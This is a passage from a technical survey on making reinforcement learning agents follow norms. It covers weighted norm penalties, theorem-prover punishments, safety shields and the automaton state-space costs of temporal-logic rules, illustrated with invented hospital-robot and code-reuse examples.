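In an older approach, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, assigned a weight directly to each norm and let the agent suspend any norm for one step at a time. While a norm is suspended, its automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. A planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected discounted penalty.

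Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200) and don't let people come to harm (40,000). In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and a person in the next room, who is probably on the phone. With γ = 0.99, the robot has three options:

- *Ignore the glass.* The person has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step, so a single step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001.
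- *Vacuum it up.* This damages the robot and costs 200.
- *Warn the person and leave the glass there for good.* The person is still on the phone with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives, so the interruption costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Never cleaning the room again costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total is 103.96.

The robot interrupts the call, but this result depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.996, the penalty for leaving the room dirty forever would work out to 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

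These weights express how much each norm matters, unlike a bolt's punishments. A designer can therefore set them without knowing the environment, but the planner needs to know every transition probability. Neufeld and colleagues say that the method does not address permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Asking a theorem prover which norm applies

The theorem prover that Neufeld used during training in 2022 resolves conflicts between rules before the agent receives any punishment. Its logic allows one rule to defeat another. In her example, a driver must not exceed the speed limit but ought to speed when taking a dying child to hospital. If the second rule has priority, the prover derives that the driver ought to speed, and speeding goes unpunished. With a restraining bolt, the driver would still be punished for speeding unless the designer had added an exception.

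That seems right for the parent, who did not choose the emergency. It is less satisfactory if the agent created the conflict, say by making two incompatible promises. Neufeld points out that an agent that receives no penalty for violating the defeated norm has no incentive to avoid such situations. The bolt gives it that incentive, but also penalizes the blameless parent. To treat the two cases differently, either method would need a record of how the conflict arose.

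The 2022 method also could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Once an agent had violated an obligation, every remaining action received the same punishment, including the one that would have made amends. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) addressed this by counting the violations each action involves, so that making amends is punished less than doing nothing. She also computed the prover's answers in advance and stored them, which made training much faster.

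In the small maze, an ordinary Q-learner ate 0.85 ghosts per game and won 69% of its games. Training with the prover's punishments reduced the ghosts eaten to 0.14 per game and raised the win rate to 82%. Neufeld also used the prover to block forbidden actions during play. The ordinary learner then ate no ghosts but won only 47% of its games, because it had never learned to plan around the ban. With the same blocking, the learner trained with punishments won the most games, 86%, and ate 0.001 ghosts per game.

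## A ban on entering a ward after contamination, enforced by removing actions

An agent that is penalized for breaking a rule can still break it when the gain exceeds the penalty. A shield prevents this by running the rule's automaton alongside the agent and removing, at each step, the actions that could lead to a violation. The agent can choose any of the remaining actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

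In this constructed example, a hospital robot treats infectious patients in ward A and delivers meals to ward B. Once it has touched a patient in ward A, it must not enter ward B until it has disinfected itself. With the labels *touches*, *disinfects* and *enters B*, which never occur on the same step here, the automaton has three states:

- In *clean*, where it starts, {touches} leads to *contaminated*, and nothing else changes the state.
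- In *contaminated*, {disinfects} leads back to *clean*, and {enters B} leads to *violated*.
- In *violated*, every label set leads back to *violated*.

A corridor connects the two wards and a washroom. The robot can wait in any room or move between the corridor and any other room. It can also treat a patient in ward A and disinfect itself in the washroom.

Four rooms and three automaton states give a product of 12 states. The four violated states can merge into one, since the rule stays broken wherever the robot goes next. The pair (ward B, contaminated) cannot occur, because entering ward B while contaminated puts the automaton in *violated*, and the robot cannot become contaminated inside ward B, where nobody is infectious. That leaves one violated state and seven ordinary states, and the robot has 22 actions in total across the seven.

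### Bad prefixes and duties that never fall due

If the robot treats a patient, goes to the corridor and enters ward B, its trace is {touches}, {}, {enters B}. Nothing it does afterwards can undo the breach, so this finite trace is called a bad prefix. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix, which means each breach happens at a definite step. For every safety property in linear temporal logic (LTL), the version of LTLf for infinite runs, there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds its shields on this automaton. For the hospital rule, it is the automaton above, with *violated* as its only accepting state.

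The duty to disinfect at some point, ◇disinfects, has no bad prefixes, because a breach becomes certain only when the run ends, as with the borrower's duty to repay. Putting the job off never rules out doing it later, so a robot that works indefinitely can put it off forever without taking a forbidden step. A shield therefore cannot make the robot disinfect. At most, a designer could remove actions that make disinfecting impossible, such as locking the washroom for good.

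Infinite runs also need a different test for acceptance, because they have no last step at which to check the automaton's state. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a property of finite traces and bases acceptance on how many of an infinite run's prefixes have it. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Prefixes with the property | Name | Example | What the automaton must do |
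|---|---|---|---|
| All | Safety | Never enters ward B contaminated | Never reach a violated state |
| At least one | Guarantee | Disinfects at least once | Reach an accepting state once |
| Infinitely many | Recurrence | Is clean again and again | Return to accepting states forever |
| All but finitely many | Persistence | Eventually stays clean for good | Leave the accepting states only finitely often |

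Every LTL formula is equivalent to a combination of these four kinds using "and", "or" and "not". A planner can then search for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula over the whole infinite run. It can therefore plan for a duty without a deadline, even though no finite observation of the robot could establish a breach.

A duty to disinfect becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. If the rule is "disinfect within ten steps of touching a patient", any violation happens at a definite moment, which the automaton can detect by counting the steps.

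### Computing the shield

The algorithm for an absolute shield, which allows no risk of a violation, works backwards from the breach:

1. Mark the violated product state.
2. Remove every action that has any chance of leading to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If every move in the hospital succeeds, the algorithm removes one action. A contaminated robot in the corridor can no longer go to ward B, but it can still wait, return to ward A or go to the washroom. The other 21 actions remain.

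Alshiekh and colleagues describe the calculation as a game in which the environment can produce any outcome the model allows. The unmarked states are those from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. The model can be coarse, as long as it includes everything that could happen. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield removes no more actions than necessary. For every removed action, there is an environment consistent with the model in which taking that action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can eliminate.

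Their example of planning ahead is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water can flow in at up to two litres a second. Whenever the controller opens or closes the valve, it must keep that setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton has to remember recent switches. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. A check that looked only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve at 97 litres.

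A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or wait for the agent to choose and replace an unsafe action with a safe one. In the second case, the agent can also receive a penalty for proposing an unsafe action, so it can learn from the mistake without carrying out the action. But it may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on.

### A slippery corridor

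Suppose the corridor slopes towards the open door of ward B. Whatever the robot tries to do in the corridor, it now has a 10% chance of sliding into the ward.

| Round | Actions removed | States marked |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | *violated* |
| 1 | All four actions in (corridor, contaminated) | (corridor, contaminated) |
| 2 | "Go to the corridor" in (ward A, contaminated) and (washroom, contaminated) | None |

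The robot may still treat a patient, but after that it can never leave ward A. This keeps it from breaking the rule, but also from delivering any more meals. If the reward for delivering meals is high enough, the robot will learn not to treat anyone.

The ban spreads further if the robot cannot stay in ward A. Suppose nurses send it out after each treatment, so its only action in (ward A, contaminated) is going to the corridor. Round 2 removes that action and marks the state. Round 3 then removes "treat" from (ward A, clean), so the ban on entering ward B also prevents the robot from treating patients in ward A. The robot may still visit ward A, because it can leave clean, and sliding into ward B while clean is harmless.

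The algorithm gives the same result even if the chance of sliding is one in a billion, because it only checks whether an outcome is possible. Putting a washbasin in ward A would make treatment permissible again, because the robot could disinfect itself before leaving. The rule's wording is the same in each case, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone which actions the shield will remove.

### Limits on risk

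Probabilistic shields allow some risk. In the version used in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the designer chooses a limit θ and a number of steps h to look ahead. The shield allows an action if the agent can still keep the probability of a violation in those h steps at or below θ.

A contaminated robot that leaves ward A and heads straight for the washroom has a 10% chance of sliding into ward B. If the limit on this risk is 5%, the robot has to stay in ward A, but if the limit is 20%, it can leave for the washroom. Both limits rule out deliberately walking into ward B, because that has a 100% risk.

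This shield does not account for risks the robot has already taken. Each trip to the washroom is within the 20% limit, so the robot can make one after every treatment. After ten trips, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent a violation budget for the whole run and adding what remains of it to the product state. A violation counts as 1, and the expected budget after a step must not exceed the budget before it. Suppose the hospital robot starts with 0.2. If v is what remains after a safe trip to the washroom, then

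0.1 × 1 + 0.9v ≤ 0.2,

so v is at most 0.111. By the same calculation, at most 0.012 remains after a second safe trip. A third trip would need 0.1, so the robot can no longer decide to make one. (The shield also permits randomised choices, so it could still go with a probability of about 12%.)

The two shields therefore enforce different rules with the same number. One limits the risk ahead at each moment, so the robot can take that risk every day. The other limits the chance that the robot ever breaks the rule, which is closer to what most people would understand by "a 20% risk of violation", but it allows a robot with a long working life very little risk each day.

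### Shields built from data

These calculations assume that the designer knows the chance of sliding. If the designer has to estimate it, a shield can use an interval instead of a single number. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is between 10% and 30%, where the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it.

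Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate such intervals from a fixed set of past observations. For N observations, the interval extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) on either side of the estimate, where δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. Suppose the hospital robot has slid 4 times in 40 crossings. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.19, so the risk could be as high as 29%, and a robust shield with a 20% limit would keep a contaminated robot in ward A. At the same rate of sliding, the robot would need 150 crossings to bring the upper end down to 20%. This calculation covers only one probability, and a guarantee for the whole model needs more data. If the designer pools the data from both automaton states, the robot could make these crossings while clean, when sliding into ward B breaks no rule.

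Galesloot and colleagues tested their shields with two existing methods for improving a policy from past data. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man maze, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal, like the robot that stays in ward A.

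In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields that relied on single estimates often missed the required level of safety when samples were small or moderate, although the agents earned high rewards. Robust shields met the requirement, but in a slippery Pac-Man maze the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build one. These results come from three training runs per setting and 15 test episodes per evaluation, too few to detect small shortfalls.

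Brorholt and colleagues studied an agent that collects the data while it learns and gets a new shield every 1,000 episodes. Safety and reward depended heavily on how far the shield looked ahead. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. The road with the higher reward carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

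Assuming the worst did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft environment, the robust shield kept the agent on a mediocre route it knew well because unexplored alternatives looked riskier. The agent also chose a random action 5% of the time during training, and the shield did not restrict these choices. This exploration helps to correct a shield that is too strict, but it also means the agent can violate the rule while it learns. An absolute shield with a correct model would have prevented such violations.

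### Side constraints and the minimisation of violations

Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasted two ways a moral theory can forbid rights violations. It can make minimizing total violations part of the goal, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", or it can limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. The second kind of theory forbids violating one innocent person's rights even to stop a mob from violating many more, which the first kind would recommend.

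Punishments put a prohibition into the agent's goal, which is why a restraining bolt can favour one breach now over two later ones. A shield handles such a trade differently. Suppose, in another constructed case, that the hospital robot is contaminated, the corridor is level, and the washroom has run out of disinfectant. A trolley in ward B has some, but it will leave after the next step. At steps 3 and 5 there are fire drills, when every other door locks and the robot's only possible move is into ward B. Each entry while contaminated costs a punishment of r, and the automaton resets to *contaminated* after each breach. With γ = 0.9, the robot has two options:

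- *Enter now.* It pays r, disinfects itself at the trolley and is clean for both drills. The total is r.
- *Stay out.* It enters ward B contaminated at both drills. The total is (0.9³ + 0.9⁵)r, about 1.32r.

The robot enters now no matter how large r is. Nozick considered imitating a side constraint by giving a person's own violations infinite negative weight, so that no number of violations by other people could outweigh them. Infinite weight would not help here, because it would make both options infinitely bad.

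A shield that looks one step ahead removes the action of entering ward B now. The robot stays out for the moment but enters twice later, during the drills, when it has no choice. A defender of side constraints would accept this, and might add that the forced entries are not wrongs, even though the automaton counts them as violations.

If the lookahead is long enough to cover the first drill, every action leads to a certain violation. When no action is safe, Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows every action that is about as safe as the safest one. Here all actions have probability 0 of avoiding a violation, so the shield allows the robot to enter now.

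The one-step shield is therefore the closest match to Nozick's idea, because it removes only the actions that are themselves violations. A shield with a longer lookahead is also meant to prevent later violations, so it can forbid a harmless action such as treating a patient. That can be reasonable, just as someone should not make a promise she knows she will be unable to keep. But designers should know that adding lookahead gives the robot a duty of precaution in addition to the original prohibition.

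Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or give way to avert a moral catastrophe, and how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking it is itself a violation. Choosing θ gives a numerical answer to the second question but does not justify it.

### When no action is left

The algorithm marks every state that runs out of actions and removes every action that could lead to a marked state. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent therefore always has at least one safe action, provided that it starts in an unmarked state and the model is correct. This answers a common objection to shields, that they may leave the agent with no allowed action, but it does not cover an agent that starts in a marked state or one whose model missed something. For example, a robot that is already contaminated when someone switches it on in the sloping corridor has no safe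 action.

Galesloot and colleagues say that, strictly, no shield exists in such a case, and their guarantees assume that the case does not arise. In practice, they use the same fallback as Brorholt and colleagues, which allows any action whose safety is within a margin κ of the safest action's. With a limit of 5% and κ = 0.01, the fallback would let the robot in the sloping corridor go to the washroom or back to ward A, each with a 10% risk. It would rule out walking into ward B, and also waiting, because waiting one step and then leaving has a 19% risk. This result is sensible, but the fallback did not work well in the fire-drill case, because it compares the chances of at least one violation and does not account for the number of violations.

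A designer could also add an action that is always safe, such as stopping and calling a nurse. If every rule is a ban on doing something, a robot that can always stand still can obey them all. This works on a level floor but not on a sloping one, where the robot can roll. It also fails if the robot has duties to act, such as answering an alarm in ward B. The designer must then rank or weight the rules, as for Pac-Man. An agent that can always stop may never do its job, like the car that stays in the garage.

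### Learning the permitted actions by watching

All these shields start from a rule that someone has written down, but Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, had an agent infer what it may do by observing others who already follow the norms. The agent treats an action as obligatory in a state if every demonstrator takes it there, and as permitted if only some do. It treats all other actions as forbidden unless it has evidence to the contrary. These inferred constraints then work as a shield, removing the forbidden actions while the agent learns its task.

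They tested the method in a simulated supermarket, where the agent had to walk to the shopping baskets. The demonstrations were 1,000 trajectories from an agent that had already learned the task with punishments for violations. The new agent learned a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it had a decision to make. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training and committed no violations. An ordinary Q-learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do the task reliably.

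Most of these 278 "obligations" are probably just efficient steps towards the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action may look obligatory only because it is the best one available. The zero violations depend on every move succeeding. If a robot slipped into a position that no demonstrator had visited, it would have no permitted action there. Scheutz and Little point out that ordinary shielding does not solve this problem, because it assumes that every state has a safe action.

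The method can enforce a rule about the past only if the state records the relevant past events. Suppose a robot watches others in the hospital corridor and records only their positions. It sees clean robots go to ward B and contaminated robots go to the washroom, and concludes that both moves are permitted in the corridor. It could then carry an infection into ward B by copying a robot that had followed the rules. If it also recorded whether each robot was contaminated, it would learn separate lists of permitted actions for clean and contaminated robots. Scheutz and Little suggest using reward machines to switch between such contexts.

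## A ban on reusing codes, and how fast the state space grows

The automata for the prohibitions so far had only a handful of states. The next rule, an invented example, is just as easy to state but needs far more memory. A software agent authorises bank transfers with single-use codes of n bits, and it must never submit the same code twice. The ban on punishing anyone twice for the same offence has the same form.

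### One state for each set of used codes

With n = 1 there are two codes, 0 and 1. The agent may have used neither, only 0, only 1, or both, and the codes it may still submit differ in each case, so the automaton needs four states. In general there are 2^n codes, each used or unused, which gives 2^(2^n) possible sets of used codes.

No cleverer automaton can manage with fewer states. Any two different sets differ in at least one code. Submitting that code is a violation after one history and permitted after the other, so the automaton must be in different states after the two histories. (The count assumes that the penalty is on the transition, as in a reward machine, and that the automaton carries on after a breach.)

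In a second constructed rule, an agent receives one message per step and must not transmit if the message it received exactly n steps ago was confidential. The agent has to remember which of the last n messages were confidential, which takes 2^n states. A single countdown is not enough, because several confidential messages can arrive within n steps of each other. If the rule instead bans transmitting at any time within n steps after receiving a confidential message, the agent only needs to remember how long ago the latest one arrived, and n + 1 states are enough.

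| n | Codes | States for the reuse ban | States for "exactly n steps ago" | States for "within the last n steps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 16 | 5 |

With 20-bit codes, which have about as many possible values as six-digit passcodes, the number of states for the reuse ban has 315,653 digits. Yet a computer can store any one set of used codes in 128 kilobytes, with one bit per code. The number of states grows so fast because an automaton written out state by state must list every set that this memory might contain.

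### Three sources of growth

The automaton can be much larger than the formula it comes from. In pure-past logic, the formula for a forbidden transmission is transmits ∧ Yⁿ confidential, where Yⁿ is the "yesterday" operator applied n times. Each extra step of delay adds one operator to the formula and doubles the number of automaton states.

Combining several automata multiplies their numbers of states. Suppose a hospital's record system must not share a patient's file without that patient's consent, and each patient can give or withdraw consent at any time. Tracking one patient's consent takes an automaton with two states, so tracking twenty patients takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 combined states. If the patients signed in a fixed order and nobody could withdraw, only 21 of these states could occur.

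Pairing the automaton with the environment multiplies the sizes again. A robot that carries the files around an office of 12 cells would have up to 12,582,912 product states. The environment is often the larger factor, since 30 yes/no variables give over a billion ordinary states. But the pairing adds no states if the environment already records what the automaton tracks. If the bank's server shows the agent which codes are spent, each ordinary state pairs with only one automaton state.

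When a formula is translated into an automaton, the worst-case size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the formula's length for LTLf and singly exponential for pure-past logic, according to De Giacomo and colleagues. For a formula of length m, these bounds are on the order of 2^(2^m) and 2^m, up to constants in the exponents. Many long formulas still have small automata.

### Why equally expressive logics give automata of such different sizes

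LTLf formulas and pure-past formulas can describe the same sets of traces. The difference in size comes from how long the formula has to be, as the reuse ban illustrates.

Let the labels be *submits* and b₁, …, bₙ, where bₖ is true if the k-th bit of the code is 1. Let *end* stand for ¬○true, which holds only at the last step of a trace. In LTLf, "the last step reuses a code" is

◇(end ∧ submits) ∧ ◇(¬end ∧ submits ∧ (b₁ ↔ ◇(end ∧ b₁)) ∧ ⋯ ∧ (bₙ ↔ ◇(end ∧ bₙ))).

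The second half requires some earlier submission to agree with the last one on every bit. Each additional bit in the code adds one bracket to the formula. If the designer attaches a penalty to this formula and evaluates the formula at every step as if the run ended there, the agent receives the penalty once for each reuse.

A pure-past formula cannot make this comparison bit by bit. It starts from the present and can refer to an earlier submission, but from there it can only go further back, so it has no way to return to the present code and compare the two. It has to go through the codes one at a time. Write submits_c for "submits code c", and let O, read "once", mean that something was true at some step up to now. The formula is then

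(submits_00 ∧ Y O submits_00) ∨ (submits_01 ∧ Y O submits_01) ∨ ⋯

with one bracket per code. That is 16 brackets for four bits and over a million for 20.

Evaluating a pure-past formula only requires storing one truth value for each temporal operator and updating these values at every step. A formula with m temporal operators therefore needs at most 2^m automaton states. The reuse ban needs 2^(2^n) states, so any pure-past formula that expresses it must have at least 2^n temporal operators.

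An automaton for an LTLf formula has to track what the rest of the trace must do to make the formula true. This requirement can be any combination of the formula's subformulas joined by "and" and "or", and m subformulas allow up to 2^(2^m) different combinations. In the example, once an agent has used 01 and 10, the requirement is "the last code is 01 or the last code is 10". Each used code adds an alternative, and each set of alternatives needs its own state.

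Both formulas need 65,536 automaton states for four-bit codes, but the LTLf formula is exponentially shorter, so the size of its automaton is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

An LTLf formula has a much smaller worst-case automaton if the machine reads the trace backwards, a result that *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* traces to a 1981 theorem about automata. An auditor who reads the agent's log from the end sees the last code first and has to remember only that code while looking for a match, which takes one state per code and a few more. An agent that acts as the trace unfolds does not know which code it will want to submit later, so it has to remember every code it has used.

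The mirror image of the rule confirms this. The agent submits a code at the first step and may never submit that code again. Pure-past logic can express this ban in a short formula, because every later step can refer back to the unique first step, bit by bit. But the automaton for four-bit codes has only 17 states, one for the start and one for each possible first code.

The same paper recommends pure-past logic for properties that people naturally describe in terms of the past. But the reuse ban, "Never submit a code that was used before", is such a property, and its pure-past formula is long because the logic can't express "the same code" without listing the codes. Translating from the LTLf version doesn't help, and the best known general translations between the logics take triply exponential time in the worst case.

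Planning is easier if every action has a certain outcome, because the planner can then use a nondeterministic automaton, one that may guess. Such an automaton is at most exponentially larger than its LTLf formula. For the reuse formula, it could guess which early code the agent will repeat and store only that one. When outcomes depend on chance, guessing isn't safe in general, because what the automaton stores has to be right for every outcome.

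### Merging states and leaving some unbuilt

Minimisation merges automaton states when the distinction between them doesn't affect later verdicts. It would reduce a needlessly large automaton for "within the last n steps" to n + 1 states, but it can't shrink the automaton for the reuse ban, because every state is needed.

The environment can allow further merging of states. Thiébaux and colleagues call a product process minimal if every state is reachable and no two states with the same ordinary part give the same rewards for every possible continuation. Suppose the agent in the confidentiality example has a transmitter that breaks for good. Its earlier messages then no longer affect the rewards, so a minimal process replaces the 2^n memory states with one. Finding such merges in advance can take time and space exponential in the length of the formulas.

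A planner can instead build the process only as it explores. Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2013), in *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, a paper first presented in 2002, do this by progression, which rewrites a formula after each step into what has to hold from then on. Their language has a symbol $ that means "the reward is due now". With a negative reward attached, the ban for one code c is

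□(submits_c → ○□(submits_c → $)).

Progression leaves the formula unchanged until the agent submits c, then adds □(submits_c → $), so every later submission of c triggers the penalty. The formulas for the other codes do not change. A set of used codes enters the process only when the planner explores a run that leads to it.

If each run of the four-bit agent includes at most three transfers, 697 of the 65,536 sets can occur: the empty set, 16 sets of one code, 120 of two and 560 of three. With 20-bit codes, three transfers still allow about 1.9 × 10^17 sets. Requiring the agent to use its codes in increasing order would help more, because it would only need to remember the last code it used. The four-bit automaton would then have 17 states. This stricter rule prevents every reuse, but it also forbids going back to skipped codes.

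The process built by progression is "blind minimal", meaning as small as possible without looking ahead. It would keep recording confidential messages after the transmitter broke, because only looking ahead would reveal that the agent can't transmit again. In the best case for the 1996 method of Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, the truly minimal process is exponentially smaller than the blind minimal one. Both kinds of minimality require recognising when two differently written formulas are equivalent, which is as hard as proving theorems in temporal logic. Thiébaux and colleagues' program applies quick simplifications instead, so it only approximates minimality.

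If the search stops early, a planner that builds only some of the states may return a policy that assigns no action to some situations the agent could reach, and the designer then needs a fallback for them. The designer can also enter the ban as a constraint instead of a reward. The planner then uses progression to detect when an action would make the formula false, discards that action, and never has to build the states that follow a violation.

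### Storing truth values instead of listing states

The 128 kilobytes suggest another approach: keep the memory as separate bits and never list their combinations. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, added such bits to MDPs described by yes/no variables. Each new variable records whether some temporal formula was true one step ago. Two conditions make the result an ordinary MDP:

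- The new variables and the current state must determine whether each rule's formula is true.
- The old values of the variables, together with the state, must determine their new values.

For four-bit codes, 16 variables are enough. The variable used_c becomes true when the agent submits code c and stays true. For the confidentiality rule, n variables hold the last n verdicts, which shift by one place at each step. The method never needs more new variables than the formulas have temporal operators.

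The number of combinations does not shrink, but the planner can avoid listing them all by writing policies and values as decision trees, which test a variable only where its value matters. Bacchus and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather the trip may be too risky to attempt whenever the order came in, so that branch of the policy's tree can leave out the variables that track the order's timing. The 1996 method has to keep them because it has to work for every policy, not only the best one.

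Their counterexample has the same form as the confidentiality rule. An agent earns a reward if q is true now and p was true n steps ago. One of its actions makes q true at some unpredictable moment within the next n steps. To decide when to take that action, the agent may need to know exactly at which of the last n steps p was true. The smallest decision tree for the best policy may therefore grow exponentially with n.

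Trees can also be very large when the values are simple. In a constructed variant of the transfer task, the agent earns 1 for each new code and may choose any code. With k codes left, the best it can earn is 1 + γ + ⋯ + γ^(k−1), which depends only on k. But a tree has to test all 16 variables to count the remaining codes, so it has 65,536 leaves. Later programs used decision diagrams, which merge identical branches. A diagram for the same values needs 136 tests and 17 leaves.

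*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* applies the same principle to planning for goals. Its planner tracks whether certain subformulas are true instead of building the automaton. The translation grows only polynomially with the formula, so existing planning programs can handle pure-past goals with little overhead. The formula must still be short, though, and the one for 20-bit codes has over a million brackets.

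Neural networks can use separate memories too. In the Pac-Man experiments, the network received one input for each state of each automaton. Encoded this way, the 20 consent rules need only 40 inputs, although they have over a million combinations of states. The number of inputs depends on how the designer divides up the rules. A single automaton for the four-bit reuse ban would need 65,536 inputs, but 16 automata, one per code, would need 32. Even then, the network isn't guaranteed to learn which inputs matter in which situations.

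### How the translation methods compared in 2003 and 2006

The 1996 and 1997 methods were published without programs or experiments. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gretton, Price and Thiébaux, 2012), a 2003 conference paper, reported the first implementations, run on a 2.6 GHz Pentium 4 with 500 MB of memory. It compared progression with the structured method of 1997 and two versions of the 1996 method. The simple version tracks every subformula, while the minimising version first works out which ones matter. The simple version was often at least ten times slower, and the detailed results omit it.

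Four kinds of reward, in hand-made test problems with up to 12 propositions, gave these results:

| Reward when | Growth of the smallest MDP | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n propositions are true together for the first time | Constant factor | Structured, with unreachable states excluded | 1996, minimising |
| The propositions come true in order from the start | Proportional to n | Progression | Structured |
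| Two neighbouring propositions are true one after the other | Polynomial in n | Structured | Progression |
| All n propositions were true n steps ago | Proportional to 2^n | Structured | 1996, minimising |

The size of the MDP did not determine which method was best. The structured method did best both where the process barely grew and where it grew exponentially, but in the last case it ran out of memory for larger n while the other methods still ran. It did badly on long sequences because splitting a formula into separate truth values loses the order of the events. The planner then has to work out that order again, whereas progression handles the events one at a time.

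All the methods based on past formulas also had trouble with "within the last k steps". The smallest automaton for a single event has only k + 1 states, but the formula has a separate term for each of the k steps. "All the propositions were true n steps ago" ran faster than the equivalent "the first was true n steps ago, and the second was true n steps ago, and so on", which has n times as many temporal subformulas.

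Progression did best when many formulas carried the same reward, as a list of equally serious bans would. In one test, its MDP was at most three times the size of the original process however many formulas there were, while the minimising method's MDP grew in proportion to the number of formulas.

The journal paper by Thiébaux and colleagues added problems in which a lift had to serve passengers with special requirements. The reward was 50 for each passenger served, plus 10 for a journey in a single direction, 5 if a passenger who needed supervision had company for the whole ride, and 2 for a non-stop journey. Progression was the fastest method on these problems, and the structured method quickly ran out of memory.

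Even progression could handle only very small cases, whereas a planner for ordinary goals had solved a version of the lift problem with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much weaker computer. Each point in the lift comparison came from a single random problem, so small differences between the methods mean little.

### What a larger machine costs a learner

With 12 cells, five actions and the 20 consent rules, an ordinary Q-learner's table has 62,914,560 entries, and the learner has to visit each one repeatedly. A learner that is given the reward machine can avoid most of these visits, and a standard regret argument shows how many.

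Regret is the total reward that a learner loses during training compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Suppose the ordinary process has S states and A actions, the machine has M states, each run lasts H steps, and every reward is between 0 and 1. A learner can limit its regret by choosing the action that would be best if its estimates were as favourable as the data allow. After n tries of an action in a state, its estimate of the value of what follows has a margin of

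H√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

which is H times the margin used to build shields from data. Apart from terms that matter less as training goes on, the expected loss on each step is at most about twice this margin.

Adding up the losses bounds the regret. For N tries of one action in one state, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + ⋯ + 1/√N is less than 2√N. If the learner spreads T steps over all SA state-action pairs, the total is at most 2√(SAT). The regret therefore grows no faster than about H√(SAT), ignoring logarithms.

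A learner that treats the product process as an unfamiliar MDP has SMA state-action pairs to explore, so its bound is √M times larger. For the 20 consent rules, the bound grows by a factor of 1,024, and the learner needs about a million times as many steps to guarantee a given average loss per step.

A learner that knows the machine can count one try of an action toward every machine state, as with counterfactual experience, so it still has only SA pairs to explore. The margins must hold for all M machine states at once, which replaces δ by δ/M and widens them by a factor of about 2.2 when δ = 0.05 and M = 1,048,576. The regret bound therefore depends on the number of machine states only through a logarithm, provided that the labels are correct and the ordinary state includes everything that affects what happens next. A complicated task can still raise the bound indirectly if it needs longer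 runs, which increase H.

This reduces the experience needed but not the computation. A planner that lists the product states still has to calculate a value for each one. Under the consent rules, counterfactual experience would require more than a million updates after each step.

There is less evidence for neural networks. Neufeld and colleagues varied the training length for each set of Pac-Man norms, with 12 trials per set. For the ban on eating ghosts, 2.5 million steps were enough for DQN. Adding the exception for the blue ghost raised the number to between 5 and 10 million. For the duty to eat a ghost before the deadline, PPO did well after 10 million steps and DQN after 20 million. When this duty conflicted with the ban, PPO needed 20 million steps.

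These figures do not measure the effect of machine size, because the automata have only two or three states each and every added norm also changed the behaviour that Pac-Man had to learn. An experiment could isolate the effect by keeping the best behaviour fixed and enlarging only the memory, for instance by lengthening the delay in the confidentiality rule for an agent that never has a reason to transmit.

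## A mining task whose rule must be learned from experience

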